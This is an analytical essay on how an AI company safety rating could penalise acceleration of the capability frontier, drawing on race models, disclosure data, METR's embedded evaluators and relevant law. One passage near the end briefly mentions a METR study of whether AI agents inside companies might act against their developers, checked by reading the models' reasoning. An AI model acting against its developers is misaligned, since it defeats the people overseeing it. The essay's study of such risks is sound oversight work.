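The formula has another flaw because it uses shares. If every company doubled its pace, the shares would stay the same and no company would lose more points. If OpenAI stopped, its rivals' shares would rise. Suppose Google and Anthropic then split all the gains in the same proportion as now. OpenAI's restraint would raise Google's share from 14 to 62 percent and, at a weight of 2, lower Google's score to 0.77, well below Meta's.

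A rater can fix this by deducting grade points for each ECI point. A deduction of about 0.056 per ECI point would give the same scores as a weight of 2 on the current data, but the total deduction would rise if the frontier moved faster. The deduction still wouldn't affect the six companies without records. A company can spend as much as it likes on catching up and lose no grade points until it passes the leader.

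### Why laggards matter

Companies behind the frontier matter partly because they put pressure on the leaders. OpenAI brought some releases forward after DeepSeek released R1, even though R1 was slightly weaker than OpenAI's own o1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, claims that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, but that newer open models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that took Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. If so, Anthropic has to keep releasing better models or cut its prices.

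Laggards also spread capability when they publish their weights. Epoch AI found that the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones this year, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. The lag seems longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 is the strongest open model, and about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

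This limits how long a leader's safeguards can protect anyone. If OpenAI stops criminals from using its best model for hacking, they may be able to download a model with similar skills half a year later and remove any safeguards it has. Z.ai can't recall a model that people have already copied. The delay still helps, because software companies can use those months to fix the weaknesses that the stronger model found. But a rating that gives OpenAI the whole penalty and Z.ai none doesn't account for the misuse that becomes possible when the delay ends.

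A company that falls behind may take more risks to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this on 338 people recruited online. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

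The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent played no more safely than those facing 60 percent, and a player's general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns. When the two companies were level and a player had just chosen safe development, the odds of that player choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of choosing unsafe development next by about a quarter.

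The result about falling behind is weak, despite the paper's title. It was only just statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Among players who had just taken a risk against a safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment provides better evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking. That is also a reason to care about careless laggards, since a leader may respond by cutting its own precautions.

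Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, suggest that laggards can also be cautious. In their model of races between states, a laggard that isn't very capable doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. The same is true if the two sides are only moderately hostile. This suggests that a rater should worry more about companies close behind the frontier than about those far behind it. (Trager has since joined the panel that grades companies for the Future of Life Institute.)

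### Close races and crowded races

A penalty on the leader could also make the race closer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why this could be dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

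The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium for n teams is:

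s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If a team lowers its safety a little, its chance of winning rises by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra danger matters to the team only if it would have won anyway, and the chance of that is 1/n, where n is the number of teams. Each team therefore has less reason to be careful when there are more teams.

The table gives the chance of disaster according to the paper's formulas, with e = 1 and μ = 2. At that value of μ, the difference between the least and most capable team matters twice as much as giving up all precautions.

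| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, the winner of a large field is likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take shortcuts.

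When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its capability lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If its lead shrinks to 0.2, the chance of disaster doubles to 80 percent. The leader can be careful without being overtaken only as long as the runner-up would have to take too great a risk to pass it.

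The effect of a rating therefore depends on whether its penalty slows every company or only the leader. If all companies slow down equally, the gap stays the same, but if only OpenAI slows down, its rivals get closer and everyone has more reason to cut corners. Mowshowitz argues that a careful company can set an example from second or joint first place, but in this model joint first place is the most dangerous position, because neither company can slow down for safety without falling behind.

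The model also suggests that the rating itself could do harm, because publishing how close the companies are can make them less careful. This probably matters little for released models, since companies can already look up Epoch's scores and test each other's products. Scores for unreleased models would give them new information, but a rater could collect those scores in confidence and publish only broad bands.

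However, the model doesn't include time, so nobody can use a delay to prepare, and slowing the whole field has no benefit. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which makes an open AI system from a laggard harmless. The model is therefore a good argument against narrowing a careful leader's lead, but it can't show whether a delay would be worthwhile.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

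A penalty on the leader could reward laggards if it sent researchers and investors to several smaller competitors. The frontier might not slow down, because the smaller companies would put more of those resources into speed than the leader would have. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare only in some circumstances, so their model doesn't justify protecting whichever company is ahead.

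### When punishing speed does harm

A penalty on speed can also hit companies that are fast without being careless. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which companies gain speed only by skipping precautions. Two companies compete for a prize. A safe company pays for precautions and moves forward one step per round. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves s steps (s > 1), but a setback may wipe out its gains. The probability of a setback is p if the company never takes precautions, and proportionally lower if it sometimes does. Over time, companies copy whichever strategy earns more.

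Suppose the prize is large and close, and unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast. If both companies are unsafe, they reach the prize 1.5 times as quickly, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of losing it. They do better than if both were safe when 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, which means the risk is below 33 percent. But an unsafe company that races a safe one wins the whole prize, so unsafe development can spread until the risk exceeds 78 percent, even though it leaves both companies worse off once the risk is above 33 percent.

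| Risk of a setback | Better for both companies | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

For other speeds s, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). If the prize is far off, the income from each round matters more than winning, and safe companies tend to do better.

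*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds to the model safe companies that slow down an unsafe rival but lose some speed themselves, for example by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or refusing to work with it. In the middle zone, these sanctions reduced unsafe development, especially if they slowed the rival a lot and the punisher only a little. In the low-risk zone, strong sanctions did harm because they suppressed fast development that would have benefited both companies.

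Rewards, which made safe companies faster, had no such drawback in the low-risk zone, though they usually worked less well than sanctions in the middle zone. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and sanctions when it is clearly high. (The Future of Life Institute helped fund this paper and the 2026 experiment.)

A rater who fears a catastrophe shouldn't put much weight on the 33 percent threshold, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff of the companies in the race, which leaves out everyone else. If a disaster also did harm to the rest of the world equal to ten times the value of the prize, the threshold would fall to 3 percent, and punishing unsafe speed would do good in many more cases.

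The sanctions in these models are also for skipping precautions, whereas a penalty on frontier gains is for setting records. If OpenAI set its records through better ideas or more chips, the models' case for sanctions wouldn't apply to it. That case might apply to a laggard that skipped its safety tests to save time, but the combined score doesn't penalize that company for its speed. The rewards in the model would also be a strange choice for a rater who wants to slow the frontier, because they make careful companies faster. A higher practice grade would be a more suitable reward, as long as the company didn't use the goodwill to raise money for a larger training run.

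*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests a way to avoid harmful sanctions without knowing the risk in advance. Before the race, two companies can both agree to develop safely. A company that breaks the agreement faces a sanction, while companies that never agreed are free to take risks. In the short races studied, this led to good outcomes at all three levels of risk. Companies had a reason to join because many potential partners were willing to be safe only if the other side committed too.

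Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a slowdown on similar terms, since they would stop only if their competitors did. If companies agreed on a limit, such as the perplexity limit that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, a rater could take points off those that signed and then exceeded it. But the model covers only two companies at a time, and its sanctions directly slow a company that breaks its word, whereas a rater can only lower that company's grade. A real limit would also have to work even if some of the nine companies in the index, and others outside it, refused to sign.

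### Falling out of the index

A company that falls far enough behind may not get a grade. The Future of Life Institute mainly selects companies that have one of the most capable models, or that used to have one and still invest heavily in new models. For the summer 2026 edition, it consulted the April 11 rankings on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The institute also includes at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is the only European company in the index, so it would probably stay in however far behind it fell.

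DeepSeek is an example of a company that could drop out of the index. The institute kept it in without a top-ten model, but only for "one additional iteration". DeepSeek released a new model, V4, after the cutoff, which may qualify it for the next edition. If it doesn't qualify, its F would disappear from the table, even though people could still download the models that led to that grade.

No company would let its models become obsolete to avoid an F, because it would lose far more in sales than it gained in reputation. The selection rule is more of a problem for readers, because it leaves out some competitive companies. Moonshot, for example, isn't among the nine companies graded, although Cloutier and colleagues consider its Kimi K3 good enough to compete for Anthropic's customers. To cover such companies, a rater could keep grading a company for two years after it leaves the top ten,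 and add any developer whose open model is less than six months behind the frontier.

### Repairing the score

The simplest fix is a minimum practice grade. A company below it would fail, and the rater would rank only the others. With a minimum of C− (1.7), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would pass, and the other six would fail. OpenAI could then never rank below Mistral, whatever the penalty weight. The rater should set the minimum before seeing the grades, because a small change can decide who fails. For example, with a minimum of 2.0, Google DeepMind would pass by only 0.01 points.

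The minimum doesn't stop a laggard that only just passes from outranking a leader. A company with a practice score of 1.8 and no records would rank above OpenAI at any weight over about 0.62. Companies far below the minimum would also have little reason to make small improvements, since they would fail either way. Publishing their practice scores alongside the failing result would preserve some of that incentive.

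Another option is to penalize a company only if its safeguards are too weak for its capability. Suppose a company whose best model scores 150 on the ECI needs a practice score of 2.0, and each further ECI point raises that requirement by 0.1. A company that falls short loses the difference. The table applies this rule to three companies, using their best models in Epoch's July data.

| Company | Best model | Required score | Actual score | Shortfall |
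|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (161.00) | 3.10 | 2.66 | 0.44 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.29) | 3.13 | 2.28 | 0.85 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (152.72) | 2.27 | 0.88 | 1.39 |

Z.ai now gets the largest penalty, although it has never set a record. This penalty is closer to what Han and colleagues' models support, because it targets carelessness. A company could also reduce its penalty by improving its safeguards, which is easier to ask of a business than giving up its best product.

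But nobody knows what practice score should be required for a model at 161 points, and a different slope would change the results. This version would improve a practice rating by holding more capable companies to a higher standard. More importantly, though, it wouldn't penalize a company with excellent practices for accelerating the frontier, even if that company brought the next generation of models forward by six months for everyone.

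A rater could also penalize followers for the pressure they exert. For instance, the penalty could be highest for a company level with the frontier and fall steadily to zero for one 12 months behind, so a company four months behind would receive two-thirds of the full penalty. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a close race is more dangerous, and laggards close to the frontier would no longer escape the penalty.

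The charge would be hard to justify for individual companies, though. OpenAI reacted to DeepSeek's R1 within a week, but there is little evidence that it reacts to every model that is equally far behind. The charge would also treat careful and careless followers alike and discourage both from catching up, which would help whoever is already ahead. That would strengthen Mistral's complaint that a handful of companies decide what is safe. It would be easier to defend a charge for something the follower has done, such as publishing a model's weights without checking how easily people can remove its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute already has an indicator for whether companies protect safeguards from removal, so this charge could go into the practice score.

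The best option is probably to publish two separate results and no total. OpenAI's entry would show a C for practices and 77 percent of the frontier's gains, while Mistral's would show an F and no gains. Neither result could cancel out the other, and the rater wouldn't have to defend a penalty weight. Journalists might still calculate a total, but they would have to choose the weight themselves.

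Companies can advertise whichever of the separate results flatters them. Mistral could claim that it has done nothing to accelerate the frontier, and readers might take this as evidence of restraint. To prevent this, the rater could write "no record set" instead of a zero, and state how far behind the company's best model is and whether anyone can download it. On the July data, Z.ai's entry would show a D−, "no record set", and an open model about 9 points behind the best closed one.

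## What data the rating would need and who could produce it

A rater that reports practices and capability contribution separately doesn't have to choose a penalty weight, but someone still has to supply the figures. Epoch AI's public scores show which company set each record, but not how fast a company is improving the models it keeps to itself, how much of that work AI does, or whether a delay was real. The companies hold nearly all of that missing information.

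In the table, compute means computing power, both for training models and for research experiments.

| What the rater needs | What is public now | Who has the rest | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Epoch AI's estimates for some models, total capital spending of listed companies | Developers, cloud providers | Chip logs, cloud invoices, electricity bills |
| Internal capability over time | METR's estimate for Anthropic, OpenAI's perplexity series | Developers | The same tests on every company's internal models |
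| Dates of training and internal use | Rough training dates for three unreleased Anthropic models | Developers | Training logs, records of who used each model |
| Share of research done by AI | Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures | Developers | Outside researchers' ratings of a random sample of projects |
| Safety effort | Published research, some staff announcements | Developers | Payroll, chip logs |
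| Decisions to delay | Executives' statements, press reports | Executives, boards | Schedules from before and after the decision |

Public information is a poor substitute for the rest of the data. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that progress had sped up by a factor of about two, mainly because of AI.

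### Compute, dates and delays

Compute is probably the easiest item to check, because it leaves physical traces. Suppose a company claims that it trained a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can do 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, the total is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, the site should have drawn about 140 megawatts throughout. An electricity bill can confirm that the chips were running, but only the company's logs can show whether they were training a new model, running experiments or serving customers.

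However, compute is a weak measure of pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, who was writing in a personal capacity, as saying that much of the speedup in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If a company learns to train the same model with half the chips, it has become faster, but a rater who looked only at compute would think it had slowed down.

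Dates are more useful. According to The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, in August to September, and in September to October. If a rater also knew when staff began using each model, it could work out how long Anthropic had each one before anyone outside did. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022, possibly the early version of Claude that Anthropic held back before ChatGPT came out. If so, its test scores could help settle how much delay that decision caused.

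A company could make its delays verifiable by writing down its plans every quarter and publishing a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An outsider could later read the file and use the hash to confirm that it hadn't changed. Records of reserved chips and assigned staff would help show whether the planned dates had been realistic.

### The companies' own measures of AI research

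Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research. In September 2026, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If the rating model changed between February and August, part of the increase could come from more generous ratings. Outside researchers could check this by rating a random sample of projects without seeing Claude's ratings. With 200 projects, they could estimate a share of 26 percent to within about 6 percentage points.

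Even an accurate share wouldn't show how fast the company is going. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74 percent as long, making it about 35 percent faster. If Claude took as long as a person on the work it led, research wouldn't speed up. Anthropic's models were improving about 90 percent faster by the company's own benchmark index. The staff METR interviewed attributed the speedup mainly to AI assisting people, which an index of work led by AI largely leaves out.

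OpenAI measures something different. It said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. A rater can't use these figures to compare the two companies because OpenAI's can't be converted into the measure behind Anthropic's 26 percent.

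Employee surveys are less reliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for a training run.

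Anthropic's August risk report shows how much the wording of a disclosure matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

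The public version of the report appears to have contained nothing false, but METR told readers that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November and said that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had told investors that none of its models had reached its threshold for sharply accelerated progress.

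Anthropic wrote the thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. If a grade depended on that decision, the company would have even more reason to choose the more favorable of two defensible descriptions. A rater should therefore collect the underlying numbers and let someone outside the company judge whether a threshold has been crossed.

### Perplexity as a measure of pace

OpenAI's perplexity series is harder to shade in this way, because it comes from a calculation and not from anyone's opinion. Log-perplexity is a model's average surprise per token:

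log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 90, 50, 25 and 80 percent. Its log-perplexity is 0.60, so its perplexity is e^0.60, or about 1.8.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for measuring progress by perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Companies discard benchmarks once models master them, but researchers have tracked perplexity for years. It also measures progress in pretraining whether people or AI did the research. OpenAI's figures show a steep acceleration in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and compute spending, and less to automation. A rater interested in speed wouldn't need to separate these causes.

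Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, because some of any text is inherently unpredictable. If the lowest possible log-perplexity on OpenAI's test were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable surprise. If it were 0.50, the same improvement would remove a third. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the limit. A rater who gave the same penalty for every 0.01 reduction would therefore penalize the most advanced companies too lightly.

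The figures may also be less precise than they look. OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it admits is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected for this.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring surprise per byte of text, which would partly solve the problem of companies using different tokens. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes. Model A divides them into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, so its total surprise is 200 nats. Model B divides them into 200 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.95, for a total of 190 nats. B looks worse per token but predicts the text better, scoring 0.274 bits per byte to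 A's 0.289. Both models would still have to be tested on the same text, and a company whose training data resembled that text would have an advantage.

### Would companies publish the figures if a grade depended on them?

OpenAI faced no penalty for the perplexity figures it published, and it had something to gain from publishing them. Pachocki wants companies to agree on a common limit, and he could hardly ask competitors to accept one while keeping OpenAI's own numbers secret. He set neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, so OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing but didn't have to slow down.

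Microsoft followed, but the base model it reported was about level with one that OpenAI had already surpassed. A penalty on low perplexity would therefore lower Microsoft's rating less than OpenAI's. Companies that are behind would probably keep publishing, while the leaders would have the strongest reason to stop.

Companies could also keep publishing but make the numbers look worse. Suppose a model gives one token a 90 percent chance of coming next and another token 10 percent. Its developer could use a simple setting to flatten these probabilities to 75 and 25. The same token would still be the most likely, but when it was correct, the measured surprise would rise from 0.11 to 0.29. The company could report a higher perplexity without making its model less capable. An outsider with access to the full probabilities could detect this by trying different settings and recording the lowest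 perplexity.

A company could also pick a harder text, or report a base model from six months ago as its latest. To prevent this, an outsider would have to choose a secret text, test every company's models on it, and verify which models exist. The companies' own series would still be useful, and a rater could use the practice score to give companies credit for publishing them. But it would be unwise to base a penalty on figures that a company measures itself and can stop publishing at any time.

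### What embedded evaluators can see and say

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best example so far of an outsider measuring a company's internal pace. Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, figures on training compute and efficiency, headcounts, records of what it spent running AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information METR had asked for.

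Under the terms set out in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which is valuable because readers at least know that they are taking METR's word for it. But they can't check whether they would have reached the same conclusion from the hidden evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

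METR has broader access under a separate arrangement. On October 15, 2026, while the investigation was still under way, Anthropic announced that it had brought in six METR employees as embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. They have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly criticize without revealing the redacted material.

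Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at that level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A favorable finding from SecureBio is therefore weaker evidence than one from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavorable one.

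It is unclear whether the METR team will be free to report on speed. A finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace could count as a finding about risk. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company regards details of training and compute as trade secrets, and a rater would need some of those details. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for its competitors could leak what they learn, so the METR team works apart from METR's other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. If the team at another company were equally isolated, nobody at METR could compare the two companies' raw data.

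The companies also choose their own evaluators. According to NDTV, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as talks went on. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangements but thinks access has fallen somewhat short of the employee-like level promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

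Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. One big difference is that a bank can't remove examiners whose conclusions it dislikes.

### Comparing the candidates

Groups that already publish ratings or measurements could do the work, as could government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute tests models, often before release, but relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. The European AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models and can demand information.

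| Candidate | Access | Freedom to publish | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Public material, survey answers | Full | Campaigns for AI regulation |
| SaferAI | Public frameworks | Full | Grades against a standard it wrote |
| Epoch AI | Released models, public data | Usually full | Developers have funded some of its work |
| METR | Internal data at companies that agree | Subject to redactions | Depends on companies for access |
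| UK AI Security Institute | Some unreleased models | Limited by agreements | Its government wants AI investment |
| European AI Office | Can demand documents and access | Limited by confidentiality law | Answers to the European Commission |

The Future of Life Institute is free to say what it likes, but it lacks internal data and has taken a side on whether anyone should build superintelligence. Elon Musk, who now runs xAI, gave it $10 million in 2015. The institute doesn't seem to favor his company, which it has given an F, but another company with a bad grade could still cite the donation. SaferAI has experience applying detailed criteria consistently, but to documents rather than measurements of speed.

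Epoch AI has the right technical skills, but it has accepted confidentiality terms from a developer that a body rating companies couldn't accept. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract kept it from disclosing OpenAI's role until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, with a record score on those problems. There is no evidence that the score was wrong, but Epoch later said it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open.

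METR avoids payments from developers. It is funded by donations and says on its website that it doesn't accept compensation for risk assessments, although companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR announced in August that donors had committed about $71 million over six months in 2026, so it is unlikely to need a developer's money soon. But it can't do this kind of work without a developer's permission, so a company could punish a harsh report by refusing the next investigation.

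A rater could ask the British institute for a second opinion on the same data. The institute would not be fully independent of METR, because the two are partners. METR also gives technical help to the European AI Office. The British government has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore the use of AI in public services, so its institute might find it awkward to rank them. For the second opinion to be useful, both teams would at least have to write down their estimates before seeing each other's.

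Any verifier would also become a target for spies. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A single body holding the training data, compute figures and test scores of nine developers would be a far more attractive target. Leaving the data at each company and taking away only the results would be safer.

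### What the law makes companies disclose

The European AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU must document their training compute and training time and hand this over on request. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations. Since August 2026, the Office has been able to fine developers that don't comply. But it has to protect trade secrets, so it couldn't simply pass the figures to a rater. The Act also says much less about models that a company only uses internally.

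California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further in covering internal use. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. The public can't get these summaries through the state's public records law. The companies must also publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes the model's release date. They must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit or any figures for training compute or the pace of internal development.

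Since its stock market debut on November 19, 2026, Anthropic has also had to file quarterly and annual reports on its finances, including research spending, major commitments and important risks. A rater could use these reports to see whether Anthropic was spending more on research. No securities rule specifically requires Anthropic to disclose the capability of unreleased models or the share of research done by AI.

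The pressure to disclose may even have been greater before the shares went on sale. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue if the registration statement leaves out a required fact or one needed to keep it from being misleading. The company's ordinary reports after that fall mainly under a general anti-fraud rule. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the main part of that rule only if it made something the company said misleading.

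This makes publishing voluntary figures riskier for a listed company than publishing none. Mowshowitz warns that if Anthropic published a perplexity score now, investors could dispute every choice behind the calculation, as well as the score's absence from the prospectus. A private company such as Mistral doesn't have the same problem.

Legislation could close some of these gaps. Amodei has proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments and embedded evaluators, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that the success of such a plan would depend on the regulator. He also fears that companies with large legal teams would write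 the rules. Congress could subpoena some information without a new law. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic, and would have the subpoena cover METR's unredacted report.

### Can competitors share figures on their pace?

Antitrust law limits what companies can do with such data. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models by three months, their customers could argue that they had formed a cartel to restrict supply, even if the companies did it for safety. Amodei acknowledged in his first essay on pacing that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

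Companies take less risk if each sends figures to a rater on its own, because this involves no agreement between competitors. No court appears to have ruled against a rating of this kind. But companies can still break the law by exchanging sensitive information through an intermediary. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that shared salary data, a federal appeals court said such exchanges are more worrying if the data is recent, identifies individual companies, and is hidden from the public.

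American authorities used to accept some exchanges of this sort if an independent party collected the data, the data was more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed without any one company's figures being identifiable. They withdrew this guidance in 2023. A rating of named companies would have failed the last condition, but an independent rater could still collect the data itself and publish only figures more than three months old. It could also release them to everyone at the same time.

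Future schedules are the most sensitive data, because a company that knew when a rival would release a model could time its own release accordingly. But outside verifiers need those schedules to check claims of delay. Only the verifiers should see them, and they should publish only the number of days of delay they can confirm.

### One body to verify and another to judge

METR has access to information inside AI companies but doesn't want to grade them, while the Future of Life Institute grades them without that access. A verifier like METR could establish a short list of facts about each company, and an organization like the Institute could publish grades based on them. This would let the publisher grade companies without seeing their trade secrets, and the verifier would not have to argue that speed is bad.

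The verifier could use the same form for every company. The form might state how many ECI points the company's best internal model gained in the past year, when the company finished training it, how long staff had used it before release, and how many days of delay the verifier could confirm. Companies would agree to the form before the investigation, so they couldn't redact an answer just because they disliked it.

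There is a precedent for doing this at several companies at once. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers. The companies let METR test internal models and read the reasoning the models wrote before answering, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company and asked that company to approve the release of non-public evidence. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. But METR wasn't grading the companies, and they might have been less willing to take part if it had been.

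Applying the idea to METR's later findings about Anthropic shows how imprecise the facts would be. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 15 points a year. METR's central estimate implies that they now gain about 29, but its range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate allows anything from about 20 to 45. If a publisher gave one grade for gains of 20 to 30 points and a worse one for gains above 30, Anthropic could get either grade. The verifier would have to publish the range, and the publisher would have to decide whether to use the lower end, as it might for contributions to the public frontier.

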